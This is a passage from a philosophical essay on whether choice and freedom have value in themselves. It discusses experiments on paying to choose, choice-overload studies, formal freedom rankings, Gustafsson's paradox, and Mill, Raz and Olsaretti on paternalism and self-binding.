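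On average, participants would pay 5.0% of the lottery's expected value to choose. About 54% would pay to choose, offering 14% on average, while 27% would pay an average of 9% to avoid choosing. The remaining 19% wouldn't pay either way. A person would have had an ordinary reason to choose if the researchers had misjudged which lotteries she liked equally. Such mistakes don't explain the result, because the average was 5.6% among the half of the sample whose earlier choices were highly consistent. The stakes were tiny, however. One lottery had an expected value of 1,350 points, and 5% of that is less than seven pence.

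The share of people who want to choose may also depend on where they live. *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, by Freundt and Herz, found that a preference for choosing was widespread across nine countries but differed starkly between them. Within countries, the preference was stronger among people who highly valued self-reliance and personal identity.

### Why they pay

A principal may keep control because she wants power over the agent, because she dislikes having another person decide what happens to her, or because she just wants to carry out her own decision. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux tried to separate these motives with 274 principals in France and Japan. Some principals faced a human agent. Others faced a computer, which ruled out both power over another person and interference from one. A third group faced a computer that decided on behalf of a human who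 had no say, so principals could have power over a person without facing interference from one.

French principals valued control at about 41 points when the other party was a human, 42 when it was a computer acting for a human, and 37 when it was a computer alone. In Japan the figures were about 19, 31 and 41. Removing power and interference hardly changed the value of control in France and raised it in Japan. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that self-reliance, the wish to carry out one's own decision, was the only significant motive in either country.

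This would fit the idea that Ines, the carpenter whose own application settled her trade, has something Marta lacks, even though nobody interferes with Marta. But Ferreira and colleagues measure self-reliance by the whole amount that principals give up when facing a computer, so if the game confuses people into asking for too much effort, all of that confusion counts as self-reliance. They measure power and interference by subtracting one group's result from another's, which cancels out any error common to all the groups.

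Other experiments point to different motives. Neri and Rommeswinkel, in *Decision Rights*, concluded that most participants valued decision rights because they disliked interference, and cared little about freedom or power. In one version of an experiment by Freundt and colleagues, a coin toss replaced the person who would otherwise choose. The average amount people would pay to choose for themselves fell by half but stayed above zero. This suggests that people object partly to having someone else choose for them and partly to not choosing, at least when the choice is between lotteries. Ferreira and colleagues think their result may differ from Neri and Rommeswinkel's because their principals had already made a decision and wanted it carried out, which may have crowded out other motives.

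Freundt and colleagues also allow that their results may have little to do with autonomy, since some people may dislike leaving a decision to chance and others may like it. To a participant, a stranger's choice between two equally good lotteries is much like a random draw, so the experiment can't distinguish a taste for choosing from a distaste for randomness.

### When there are too many jams

These experiments mostly concern whether a person gets to decide at all. Having more options is a different matter, and the best-known evidence suggests that it can backfire. For *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in an upmarket California grocery, with 24 jams at some times and 6 at others. When there were 24 jams, 60% of passing shoppers stopped, compared with 40% when there were 6. Everyone who stopped received a coupon for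 a dollar off any jar. About 30% of those who had seen 6 jams bought a jar, compared with 3% of those who had seen 24.

A shopper who leaves without jam may be no worse off, so this result is better evidence about sales than about well-being. Another of Iyengar and Lepper's experiments is more informative. Students chose a chocolate from a selection of 6 or 30, or received one they hadn't chosen, and then rated their satisfaction with it on a seven-point scale. The average was about 6.3 for those who chose from 6, 5.5 for those who chose from 30, and 4.9 for those who had no choice. People who cite the study against large selections rarely mention that the students with no choice were the least satisfied.

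In *The Paradox of Choice*, the psychologist Barry Schwartz developed such findings into a general case against abundant choice. Comparing many options takes time and effort. A person may later regret each good option she rejects, and a large selection raises her hopes for the one she picks. If it disappoints her, she has only herself to blame. Schwartz suggests that this self-blame may have contributed to rising rates of depression in the United States.

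Later reviews found no such general effect. Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues (2010) combined 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants and found that the average effect of a larger selection was almost exactly zero. Some experiments found that more options did harm, while others found that they helped. Alexander Chernev and colleagues (2015) analysed 99 results from about 7,200 participants to find out what made the difference. They found that people are more likely to suffer from a large selection in four circumstances:

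- The task is hard, for example because time is short or each option has many features.
- No option stands out as the best.
- People don't already know what they like.
- People want to make a decision with as little effort as possible.

The reviews are compatible because an average effect of zero can result from harm in some settings and benefit in others. A shopper with a favourite jam can find it among 24 as easily as among 6, and will be glad of the larger display if the smaller one would have left that jam out.

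Some philosophers still see little reason to expand choice beyond what well-off people in rich countries already have. A liberal optimist, who thinks societies should go on expanding it, can reply that most of the experiments measure how people feel shortly after a purchase. Someone who spends a tiring afternoon trying on jeans can buy the same style for years afterwards. Choosing a career from many options is even more stressful, but a slightly better career can be worth the effort over decades. How the options are presented also matters. An online shop with millions of products would be useless without categories and a search box, but with them it is easier to use than many small shops.

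A liberal optimist can also reply that people who find choosing a burden can let an expert decide or ask for a shortlist, and that adding these options to the original ones gives them more choice. The 27% in Freundt and colleagues' experiment who would pay to avoid choosing were already using a freedom of this kind. But delegating doesn't remove every burden, because a person still has to choose the expert and can still blame herself if the expert does badly.

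The broader evidence favours the optimist, though less decisively than it may seem. Ronald Inglehart and colleagues (2008) used surveys taken over time in 56 countries and concluded that how far a society allows free choice has a major effect on happiness. They measured freedom by asking people how much choice and control they felt they had over their lives. A cheerful person may feel more in control because she is cheerful, which would account for some of the correlation. A woman who can leave her marriage or change her religion will also report more control than one who can't, however many products her local shops sell, so the finding is better evidence for the value of important liberties than for the value of more consumer options.

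The optimist also points out that each doubling of income seems to add about the same amount to life satisfaction, even in rich countries. More money gives people more options, but it also gives them security and better medical care, so we can't tell how much of the added satisfaction comes from the options. The figures still count against the claim that abundance has made people miserable. Depression rates outside the United States were mostly stable before the pandemic, and the reported American increase may come from how researchers measured it.

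### Can experiments show that choice is a terminal good?

The economists use "intrinsic" much as Bhattacharya does, for any value of choice beyond the payoffs at stake, including the pleasure of choosing. Making the lotteries equally attractive doesn't remove that pleasure, so a hedonist can accept all the economists' results.

An experimenter could better test whether people value choice itself by using a random draw, like the coin in Ines and Marta's apprenticeship office. Participants would say which of two prizes they wanted, and could pay to raise the chance that their choice, rather than the draw, decided which one they got. They would never learn which had decided, so they couldn't be paying for the experience of getting their way. They would have to like the two prizes equally, because otherwise they might pay for a better chance at the one they preferred. Even then, they might pay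 because they enjoyed knowing that the odds favoured their own decision.

The hospital survey avoids part of this problem, because the respondents weren't choosing for themselves and had no feeling of control to gain. But they may have imagined that Mr Yellow would enjoy having two hospitals to pick from, since nothing in the story ruled that out.

Even if researchers found that most people value choice apart from any pleasure it gives, the majority could be wrong, just as they could be about the experience machine. But John Stuart Mill held that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, so someone who agrees with him will take such a finding seriously.

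Someone who treats popular attitudes as evidence must also count the people who would pay not to choose. Wall, who thinks autonomy is part of a good life whether or not a person cares about it, can say these people are wrong about their own good, but then can't claim much support from the people who agree. A better reply is that a person who pays to delegate has still chosen who will decide, so her behaviour shows that she dislikes making one particular choice, not that she would accept a planner she hadn't asked for.

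The overload studies can't refute the claim that choice is a terminal good, either. An extra option could be valuable in itself while making the person who has it less happy, just as friendship may be good in itself even though it exposes people to grief. The studies are relevant to how much choice we should want overall. If a 24th jam adds almost nothing to a shopper's control over her life, even slight irritation at the crowded shelf could outweigh that benefit.

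We also can't infer from the prices in these experiments how much happiness a person should give up to run her own life. If 5% were the general rate, a planner could make up for choosing someone's husband by making her a little more than 5% happier, which few people would accept. On Scanlon's account, people want to choose their own pictures and presents because those choices express something about them, and a choice between two lotteries that someone likes equally expresses almost nothing. Freundt and colleagues had to use such lotteries to make sure that choosing brought no other advantage, so they measured the value of choice where Scanlon would expect it to be small.

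## Can the value of having options be stated without contradiction?

If having options is good in itself, we should be able to say when one option set contains more of that good than another. Many respondents in the hospital survey judged freedom simply by counting hospitals, and economists have worked out what a person must believe to agree with these respondents. Gustafsson argues that no ranking of this kind can capture a terminal value of freedom, because the claims we would want to make about that value contradict each other.

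Sen warns against confusing how much freedom a person has with how important it is to her well-being. A shop with forty brands of bottled water may give its customers plenty of freedom that is worth almost nothing to them. Pattanaik and Xu's theorem is about the amount of freedom, and Gustafsson's paradox is about its worth.

### Counting options

The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990) looked for a way to rank option sets by the freedom they offer. Write A ≽ B if set A offers at least as much freedom as set B, A ≻ B if it offers more, and A ~ B if they offer the same amount. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, gives their three axioms in symbols:

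- Indifference between no-choice situations: {x} ~ {y}. People with only one option are equally unfree, whatever the option is.
- Strict monotonicity: {x, y} ≻ {x} if x and y are different. Two options give more freedom than one of them alone.
- Independence: if z is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {z} ≽ B ∪ {z}. Adding the same new option to both sets never changes their order.

Pattanaik and Xu proved that any transitive ranking that satisfies these axioms must rank sets by size, so A ≽ B exactly when A has at least as many options as B.

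The drinks on an aeroplane show why. Indifference gives {beer} ~ {water}, and adding wine to both gives {beer, wine} ~ {water, wine}. Indifference also gives {wine} ~ {juice}, and adding water to both gives {water, wine} ~ {water, juice}. So {beer, wine} ~ {water, juice}, although the two sets share no drink, and the same steps work for any two pairs. Strict monotonicity gives {beer, wine} ≻ {beer}, and adding water to both gives {beer, wine, water} ≻ {beer, water}. Since all pairs are equal, any three drinks offer more freedom than any two. Repeating the argument shows that four offer more than three, and so on.

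Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this principle naive, and many of their successors have looked for the axiom at fault. Independence is an obvious candidate. Suppose that the trolley carries two identical cans of beer and a bottle of wine. The second can alone offers as much freedom as the wine alone, so independence implies that a choice between the two cans offers as much freedom as a choice between beer and wine. In *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (2021), Cote discusses a similar example from the economist Robert Sugden, gives up independence, and measures how varied the options are. Cote treats each option as a point in a space, where similar options lie close together, and imagines a peg at each point pushing up an elastic sheet. Other things being equal, the greater the volume under the sheet, the more freedom the options offer. A second peg adds hardly any volume if it is right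 beside the first, but much more if it is far away.

Sen raises a different objection, that counting options makes three bad ones as good as three excellent ones. By that rule, a patient who can choose among three painful, useless treatments is as free as one who can choose among three effective ones. Costella (2023) writes in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* that Sen's idea that freedom depends on the value of the options started a large literature on rankings that use people's preferences.

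Such rankings have trouble with people who adapt their preferences to the options they have. Costella describes Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer until a new government bans medical schools. If Bob then comes to prefer farming, a ranking based on his current preferences implies that he is as free as he was before the ban. To avoid this, some theorists, including Pattanaik and Xu in later work, count the options that a reasonable person could rank first, whatever Bob himself prefers. But Cote points out that under this rule, gaining an option can count as making a person less free. If she has five options, each of which some reasonable person would rank first, and then gets a sixth that every reasonable person would prefer to all of them, her score falls from five to one.

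Cote concludes that the quality of the options affects the value of freedom but not its amount. The amount depends on how many options a person has, how varied and accessible they are, and how easily she could lose them. If quality also counted towards the amount, the claim that more freedom is better would be partly true by definition, but that claim is one of the things in dispute. On Cote's view, Sen is right that the patient with three effective treatments is better off, but this doesn't show that she is freer.

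### Keeping options open

In 1979 the economist David Kreps offered an account of the value of having options that does not rely on terminal value. Someone who knows exactly what she wants values a menu only for its best item. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, she gains nothing by adding B to A. Kreps also proved the converse. If a person ranks all menus consistently and never gains by adding a menu to one that is at least as good, she ranks menus by their best item.

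People often have to settle on a menu before they know what they will want, however. Kreps's second idea was that they value it by the best item under each of their possible future tastes, weighted by how likely each taste is:

V(A) = p₁ × (value of the best item in A under taste 1) + p₂ × (value of the best item in A under taste 2) + …

Suppose a diner has to book a week ahead. There is a 60% chance she will want steak, in which case steak is worth 10 to her and fish 4, and a 40% chance the values will be reversed. A menu with only steak is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. A menu with both is worth 10, because she will get what she wants either way. The fish adds 2.4 even though she will probably not eat it. A dish she would never prefer to the others adds nothing.

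This explains much ordinary behaviour, such as paying a little extra for a refundable ticket. But the added value comes entirely from ignorance about the future. The planner of world B foresees everyone's tastes and could replace each menu with a single dish without making the diner worse off. Kreps therefore describes the instrumental value of options, and anyone who thinks world B lacks something must have another kind of value in mind.

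Cote adds that people often find out what they like by trying things. Elizabeth, for example, loves opera but has never been to a ballet. She buys a ticket for *Manon*, discovers that she dislikes ballet intensely, and will choose better next time. Cote considers knowing one's own tastes both part of a good life and a means to one. But Elizabeth would have learned the same thing if the planner had sent her to *Manon*, so she needed a varied life, but not necessarily one she had chosen.

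### Carter on freedom as such

Carter holds that freedom has what he calls non-specific value, meaning value beyond that of the particular things a person is free to do. Similarly, a person can sensibly want more money before she has any idea what she would buy.

Cote sets out several of Carter's arguments that freedom has value apart from the specific things it lets people do. A prisoner who is suddenly released is overjoyed, even if he has no particular activity in mind. People's aims change, so they have reason to want freedoms they don't need yet. Liberals think the state should be neutral between different ideas of a good life, so they can't value only the freedom to do worthwhile things. Autonomy involves taking risks, sticking to principles and admitting mistakes, which people can do in almost any activity, and freedom is a necessary part of autonomy rather than a cause of it.

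Most of these arguments don't show that freedom is good in itself. Money has non-specific value but is good only for what it buys, and the argument from changing aims is close to Kreps's. The prisoner may just be glad of many good things at once, without having listed them. Neutrality is a rule about what governments may assume, and a government can follow it even if some freedoms are worthless. The argument from autonomy does make freedom part of something good in itself, but autonomy requires only enough alternatives for a person to take risks and stick to principles, which gives her no reason to want as many as possible.

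Carter also needs a way to measure freedom as such. He starts from a fraction proposed by the philosopher Hillel Steiner, F / (F + U), where F is the number of acts a person can perform and U is the number that others prevent her from performing. He then gives more weight to acts whose foreseeable effects take up more space and time. By this measure, a hiker who can start an avalanche by clapping her hands has more freedom than one who can't, whether or not anyone wants an avalanche.

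Pellegrino objects that if freedom has value whatever the options are, then for any set containing a good option there must be a larger set of worthless options that is better overall, which he calls the "liberal repugnant conclusion". For example, a woman who could only be a surgeon would be worse off than one who could choose among a million occupations, all equally pointless. But this follows only if enough worthless options can add any amount of value. Carter could say that each further option adds less than the one before, that the total never exceeds some limit, and that a surgeon's career is worth more than that limit. Pellegrino also ranks the sets as if the value of the options themselves counted for nothing, but Carter's claim that freedom has value of its own doesn't imply that nothing else has value.

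### Gustafsson's paradox

Gustafsson compares a few very small option sets without using any measure of freedom. In these sets, a person buys insurance, skips it or gets it free. Buying is safer but skipping is cheaper, so a rational person may prefer either. But every rational person would rather get the insurance free than buy it or skip it.

In what follows, one set is "better" than another if the freedom of choice it offers has more terminal value. Gustafsson argues that if freedom of choice has any terminal value, five conditions should hold:

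- The Value of Rational Diversity: if a rational person may prefer x to y and may also prefer y to x, then {x, y} is better than {x}. So {buy, skip} is better than {buy}, even for someone who would buy anyway.
- The Insignificance of Dominated Options: adding options doesn't make a set better if it already contains something that every rational person prefers to each of them. So adding "buy" to {free} is no improvement.
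- The Harmlessness of Expansions: adding options never makes a set worse.
- The Parity of No-Choice Situations: no set with a single option is better than any other, because neither offers any choice.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.

He also needs the condition that options related in this way exist. In another of Sugden's examples, one dental operation is painful, another is painless but has side effects, and a third has neither drawback. Patients can reasonably disagree about the first two, but all of them should prefer the third.

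The contradiction takes seven lines:

1. {buy, skip, free} is at least as good as {free}, because adding options does no harm.
2. {buy, skip, free} is not better than {free}, because every rational person prefers free insurance to both of the added options.
3. So {buy, skip, free} and {free} are equally good.
4. {buy, skip, free} is at least as good as {buy, skip}, because adding options does no harm.
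5. {buy, skip} is better than {buy}, because rational people may differ about whether to buy.
6. So {free} is better than {buy}. It is as good as the set of all three, which is at least as good as {buy, skip}, which is better than {buy}.
7. But {free} is not better than {buy}, because neither offers any choice.

At least one condition must therefore be false. Gustafsson rejects the Value of Rational Diversity, because it is the only one of the five that implies that some sets are better than others. If freedom of choice has no terminal value, all sets are equal in this respect and the other four conditions hold. He concludes that freedom of choice has only instrumental value.

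Sugden suggested that this style of argument proves too much. Kenneth Arrow showed that no voting method can satisfy all of a short list of plausible conditions, and by similar reasoning we might conclude that democracy isn't good in itself either. Gustafsson answers that democracy is probably only instrumentally good, and that one of Arrow's conditions is doubtful.

Someone who believes that choice is valuable in itself has to reject one of the other conditions. Three rules from earlier in this section each violate one. For Kreps's rule, suppose a person is equally likely to turn out cautious or thrifty. Free insurance is worth 10 to her either way. Buying insurance is worth 8 if she is cautious and 4 if she is thrifty, while going without is worth 4 if she is cautious and 8 if she is thrifty.

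| Rule | {buy} | {free} | {buy, skip} | {buy, skip, free} | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every option | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Insignificance of Dominated Options |
| Count options that a rational person could rank first | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Harmlessness of Expansions |
| Average the best option over possible tastes (Kreps) | 6 | 10 | 8 | 10 | Parity of No-Choice Situations |

All three rules are consistent, so we can rank these sets, and prefer {buy, skip} to {buy}, without contradiction. But Gustafsson's theorem shows that anyone who does so must make a wrong-sounding judgment about one of the other comparisons, and how much this matters depends on how wrong it sounds.

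### Hurka on saying no

The philosopher Thomas Hurka would give up the Insignificance of Dominated Options. He thinks agency is an ideal that people realise by making a difference to the world and settling facts about it. Someone with only the best of ten options can say yes to it, but someone with all ten can also "say no nine times", and is responsible for each refusal, even of options that nobody in her right mind would have accepted.

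Gustafsson imagines an employer who tells a worker that she may keep her salary or take any lower one, with no pressure to accept a cut. She can now refuse many more options, including some that would change her life, such as halving her pay. Yet it is hard to believe that the offer has given her anything of value.

He also has a general argument, which adds the inferior options in two steps. The first step adds to {free} two more free policies that differ from it only in ways no rational person would care about. This doesn't improve her freedom in any way that matters. The second step makes the two new policies worse, so that one costs money and the other provides no cover. That can't be an improvement either, because she has as many options as before and two of them are worse. She now faces {buy, skip, free}, which is therefore no better than {free}.

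Few replies to Gustafsson's paper have appeared, but Cote gives a substantial one and rejects both steps. Cote argues that even with three nearly identical policies, the woman is responsible for some tiny difference in how her life goes, and that responsibility has some tiny value. After the second step, her life could go very differently depending on what she does, so she is responsible for much more. People often do choose irrationally, for example because they are too afraid of losses, and someone who avoids such mistakes can be proud of it. Cote also quotes the narrator of Dostoyevsky's *Notes from the Underground*, who wants his choices to be independent whatever the consequences for him.

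Cote also uses responsibility to explain why the quality of options matters. If a man tells a white lie because someone will break his arm otherwise, we excuse him. If his alternative was a free holiday in New Zealand, we hold him responsible for whatever he did instead. Good alternatives make a person more responsible for what she does, so they contribute more to the value of her freedom than terrible ones.

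Cote has found a weakness in the two-step argument. Making the policies worse also makes them more different from one another, and this step is harmless only if such differences add no value. Gustafsson considers the point and answers that only low cost and safety matter here, and that the free policy already has both. That answer won't persuade someone who values responsibility, because the woman's decision now has larger consequences whatever features the policies share.

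The worker is a harder case for Cote, who has to say that the employer's offer of lower pay improves the worker's life at least slightly. A defender of choice could reduce the difficulty by saying that having one alternative matters but having more adds nothing. The worker could already resign, so the offer does nothing for her. This version is also consistent. If every single-option set scores 0 and every larger set scores 1, only the Insignificance of Dominated Options fails, and only in cases where the person previously had no alternative.

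Those cases are still awkward. Suppose one country enrols everybody in a free insurance scheme, while another lets people choose between the same free policy and an identical one for £300 a year. Everyone in the second country takes the free policy. They are responsible for having insurance in a way that people in the first country aren't, but few of them would think being offered the expensive policy had done them any good.

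### Sen's forced reading and Kramer's wall

Sen appears to reject the Parity of No-Choice Situations. Suppose you decide to read *Cymbeline* one Sunday, though you could have read any book you own. Someone could instead have ordered you to read *Cymbeline*, or to read the reminiscences of a matinee idol, which you would never have picked. Either order would reduce your freedom, but Sen thinks it absurd to say that both would leave you equally unfree.

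Gustafsson replies that neither order leaves you any choice, so they can't differ in the value of the freedom of choice they leave. He suspects that Sen means something wider, the freedom to lead the life we would choose. Cote takes a similar view of another of Sen's examples, in which one person has to walk home normally and another has to hop home on one leg. The first walks voluntarily, because she would have done so anyway, but she is no freer to do otherwise than the second.

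Sen can accept this and still say that the wider freedom is valuable. It does seem worse to be stuck with the matinee idol. But that freedom doesn't help explain what is wrong with world B, where everyone leads exactly the life they would have chosen. Whatever the woman in that world lacks must be something you also lack when someone orders you to read *Cymbeline*.

Carter and Steiner have another reason to deny that all single-option sets are equal. They measure freedom with a fraction that gets smaller as the number of prevented acts rises, so if two people can each do only one thing, the one who is prevented from doing more is less free. Cote considers two slaves who have no say in anything they do, one slightly less able-bodied than the other. On Steiner's fraction, the more able-bodied slave is less free because his master prevents him from doing more. Cote thinks that this slave has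 lost more freedom but that the two are now equally unfree, which seems the better description.

The philosopher Matthew Kramer objects that there are no single-option sets, because you can always refrain from any action you can take. Even if an unstoppable wall is moving towards you, you can walk ahead of it or stay passive and let it push you. Gustafsson answers that he defined an option set as a list of outcomes, one of which will come about, and an outcome needn't be an action. If the state will insure you however much you protest, your option set for insurance is {free}, although you can still decide how loudly to protest.

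The existence condition is also open to attack. Followers of David Hume hold that no preference is irrational in itself, so nobody has to prefer free insurance to paying for it. Cote notes that this view prevails in economics and fits a liberal reluctance to tell people what to like, but doesn't rely on it. Gustafsson replies with Sen's example of a shopper who gets the chance to buy a second car, identical to the first except for a defective gearbox. A Humean can't say that nobody could rationally want the second car. So the Humean escapes the contradiction but can't easily explain why adding the second car as an option isn't an improvement, which is much the same difficulty as Hurka's.

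### Jones and Sugden's two meanings

Gustafsson's theorem is a variation on one that Peter Jones and Robert Sugden published in 1982. They describe a prisoner whose guards stop locking his cell at night but will shoot him if he leaves. Jones and Sugden assumed that adding an option improves freedom if and only if a reasonable person could prefer it to everything already in the set. So {stay, get shot} is better than {get shot}, but no better than {stay}. Therefore {stay} is better than {get shot}, although neither set offers a choice. Gustafsson thinks this version is easier to resist, since adding the chance to stay might be an improvement only because staying is a better outcome than getting shot. His own conditions don't cover that comparison, because they require an improvement only where rational people could prefer either option.

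Jones and Sugden thought that "the value of choice" has two meanings and that we shift between them as we consider the conditions, not that freedom of choice has no terminal value. An option set can be valuable because it would satisfy people with many different reasonable preferences, or because it requires a person to make a significant choice. {free} is excellent by the first standard, since it suits both the cautious and the thrifty, but worthless by the second. The rows of the table fit this diagnosis well. Kreps's rule, which measures how well a set serves different tastes, breaks Parity. Harmlessness fails when we count the options that someone could rationally rank first, which is a rough measure of how significant the choice is.

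Gustafsson replies that if there are two kinds of value, there must also be an overall value that combines them, and his conditions should apply to that. It isn't clear why they should. {free} serves different tastes better than {buy} and requires no less choosing, so it is better overall, and the combined value violates Parity. Gustafsson could object that serving different tastes has nothing to do with freedom of choice if the person has only one option. That seems right, but it leaves significant choice as the only value under discussion, and then Harmlessness is the condition to reject.

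Gustafsson has a separate argument for Harmlessness. Suppose free insurance involves so much paperwork that, for cautious people, it is only just better than buying insurance and, for thrifty people, only just better than going without. Buying and going without still differ greatly, and people disagree strongly about them. But once the free policy is available, the decision becomes trivial. If significant choice has much terminal value, people lose a lot of that value and gain only a very slightly better outcome. One more good option has therefore made their situation worse overall, which he thinks a liberal can't accept.

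Sugden agrees that the larger set gives less scope for significant choosing. He adds that people might prefer not to face the harder decision, but that developing valuable faculties needn't be pleasant. Gustafsson points out that developing these faculties is an instrumental benefit. Anyone who thinks significant choices are good in themselves has to say that a person given a free insurance policy has lost more than she gained. Some people may feel this way about great decisions, such as choosing a vocation, but it is hard to believe about insurance.

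The philosopher Giuliano Pontara had used a similar case to attack the value of choice directly. In his case, people either choose from a set of options about which rational people could disagree, or are assigned a single outcome that everyone would find very slightly better than their favourite in the set. Pontara took the assigned outcome to be better overall, which would mean that freedom of choice was worth less than even the smallest improvement. Gustafsson shares Pontara's conclusion but doesn't find this argument persuasive. He thinks a believer in choice could reasonably prefer to choose from the set, because the planner has replaced all the options with something else rather than adding one. A believer can therefore still object to world B, as long as her account of the value of choice survives the paradox.

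### Which views of choice survive

Gustafsson argues specifically against the view that facing an option set has terminal value because of the freedom of choice it offers. People who care about choice often hold a different view.

Some defenders of freedom of choice value the act of choosing. Two people can face the same set of careers, and one thinks hard about what she wants while the other lets a friend decide. If only the first has exercised the valuable kind of agency, no ranking of option sets could reflect the difference. But suppose someone is deciding whether to buy insurance or go without, and then a free policy that is better than either option becomes available. If taking it is as valuable an act as making the original decision, then inferior options matter, because without them she would have had nothing to decide. If it is less valuable, then a good new option can deprive people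 of a valuable act. Valuing the act of choosing therefore raises the same problems as valuing the set of options, although they look smaller when we judge a whole life than when we judge one decision.

The drawbacks disappear if we stop requiring alternatives. Locke's locked room and the case of Ines and Marta already suggested that we could. A person could hold that it is good if her life follows from her own judgment, whether or not she could have done anything else at a given moment. That is a claim about autonomy, and none of Gustafsson's conditions applies to it.

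Pellegrino avoids the paradox by holding that freedom only enables other goods to have their value, but he also says that more freedom makes valuable options more valuable. One of his rankings places a valuable option with nine worthless ones above the same valuable option with one worthless one. The case of the worker and her employer is then a problem again, because the offer of many lower salaries would make her present salary worth more. Pellegrino would do better to say that a person needs an adequate degree of freedom, beyond which adding worthless options makes no difference.

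Costella has a more selective version of the same idea, based on Scanlon's account of how people express themselves by choosing. In this version, people need freedom to express themselves, and new options make that freedom more valuable only if they differ meaningfully from the ones people already have. A husband who expresses himself by choosing a scarf for his wife needs other presents he could have given her, but the option of buying the same scarf at twice the price doesn't help.

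The view that choice is a right is the least affected, since we can object to someone's taking away an option without showing that it has any value. This may explain some of the sympathy for Dostoyevsky's narrator. If the state made it a crime to accept a lower salary, many people would object, including those who see nothing valuable in being able to accept one. Gustafsson similarly suggests that laws against clearly inferior options may be bad in themselves, even if the freedom to choose those options has no terminal value.

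## What if someone wiser could choose better for us?

People sometimes make bad choices about their own lives. They smoke, marry the wrong person, or give up courses they would have come to love. The planner of world B assigned people only what they would have picked anyway, but a planner who cared about their welfare might want to choose better for them, for instance by sending Anna to the pharmacy instead of her parents' farm. Anyone who objects has to explain why the freedom to choose badly is valuable, and whether that explanation still holds when the planner really does know best.

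### Mill's rule and his exception

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. It may reason or plead with him for his own good, but not compel him. Mill thought that a person usually knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than an official does, so most interference will be mistaken. He also thought that people develop judgment only by using it, and that others can learn from their experiments in living. Finally, he held that a person's own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode" (quoted in Wall).

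A helper who knew people better than they knew themselves would undercut the argument from knowledge, and would have little to learn from anyone's experiments. The argument about judgment would still count against taking over every decision, but the helper could leave people plenty of decisions to practise on and take over only the disastrous ones, as parents do with small children. Only Mill's remark about a person's own mode of life gives a reason to leave people the disastrous decisions too.

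Mill did allow some interference. An official may pull back a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. Once the man knows the danger, he may take the risk. Mill also thought the law should treat a contract to sell oneself into slavery as void, because we leave people's choices alone out of respect for their freedom, and the seller would give up all his future freedom.

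This exception is awkward for Mill, because the seller may understand the deal perfectly. But like the wives in the polygamous marriages that Mill criticised, he would no longer direct the life he had chosen. If it matters that people go on directing their lives, the sale destroys something valuable, however freely he agreed to it. Mill asked the courts only to refuse to enforce the contract, so the man could still serve the same master for life, as long as he remained free to leave. The same reasoning would therefore not justify a ban on strict religious orders.

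### Are bad options worth having?

Raz, who described the man in the pit, held that autonomy is valuable only when a person uses it to pursue something good. So autonomy requires a range of acceptable options, but it doesn't require wicked or worthless ones. Raz still opposed imprisoning people for wrongs that harm nobody else, partly because prison takes away their good options along with the bad. That objection wouldn't apply to a planner who could remove only the bad options.

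Wall tests Raz's principle with a man who spends his time counting pebbles on a beach. Raz would say that the man must see something good in counting them, and since there is nothing good in it, he doesn't really want to do it. Wall largely agrees, but suggests that a person can gain some autonomy by deliberately turning down a worthless option for a good one. This is close to Hurka's view about saying no, and the worker whose employer offers her lower pay raises a problem for both.

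Gauguin is a harder case for Raz. In a version of his story that Wall takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, the painter abandons his family to work in Polynesia. He wrongs them, but he has built his life around painting, and he could not live on his own terms without the chance to leave. Wall concludes that Gauguin has an interest in having this option, though no one is obliged to provide it. A planner who stopped him from leaving, to protect his family, would also have prevented the paintings he made there.

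Serena Olsaretti, another philosopher, gives a more general reason to leave people free to choose badly. Intropi (2025), in *Hybrid wellbeing and the value of freedom*, sets out and extends her argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A good thing improves a person's life only if she endorses it, meaning that she takes part in it wholeheartedly.
2. People are unlikely to endorse something that they do only because they had no acceptable alternative.
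3. So people's lives tend to go better when they are free to forgo good things as well as to pursue them.

Intropi illustrates the second premise with a flight attendant who exercises every week to keep her job, because her airline will ground her if she gains weight. Without that rule, she would still exercise, perhaps a little less often, and would do it wholeheartedly.

Raz could accept this. The flight attendant has no acceptable alternative, but someone who loses only her bad options may still have many good ones. Intropi therefore considers cases where the bad option disappears. If a state made it physically impossible to smoke, some people might find cigarettes more attractive. If a family locked its members in a room together every Christmas, one of them might come to despise the gathering. These reactions are believable, but they depend on people noticing what they have lost. A generation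 that had never heard of cigarettes would probably not resent their absence.

Intropi accepts that the argument doesn't show that every freedom has value. Most people would still be glad to be alive if they had no way to kill themselves, so endorsement gives little reason to protect the freedom to do so. Intropi also considers the objection that people need only believe they are free, since a guest who wrongly thinks the door is unlocked can enjoy Christmas as much as anyone. Intropi replies that people usually know which freedoms they have, and that a liberal state should not deceive them.

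Intropi's last argument is that by leaving bad options open, a state can learn whether people endorse their lives without having to ask them. Suppose an official can see that a woman exercises but not how she feels about it. He has more reason to think she endorses exercising if she could have spent the day in bed watching television.

These are good reasons for an ordinary government to leave bad options open, but they apply less well to a much more capable helper. It could deceive people without their finding out, so the only objection left would be that deception is wrong. If it could read their minds, it wouldn't need to infer their attitudes from what they turned down. And if it could get people to embrace good lives wholeheartedly without offering alternatives, Olsaretti's argument would give it no reason to offer any. In that argument, choice is an instrumental good that helps produce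 endorsement.

### Tying one's own hands

People sometimes remove their own options. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. A gambler can ask a casino to turn him away in future. Wall calls options like the sirens' song "enticing" because people tend to take them when they are available, even against their own plans. Removing such an option can give a person more control over her life.

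Someone who values autonomy should therefore want people to be able to restrict their own future options. Being free to commit oneself means being free to give up later options, so nobody can have that freedom and also keep as many options as possible at every moment. Wall suggests judging such restrictions by how much autonomy they leave a person over her whole life. By that standard, Ulysses's restriction, which takes away a few hours of control so that he can complete a voyage he has chosen, is easier to justify than that of Mill's slave, who gives up control for the rest of his life.

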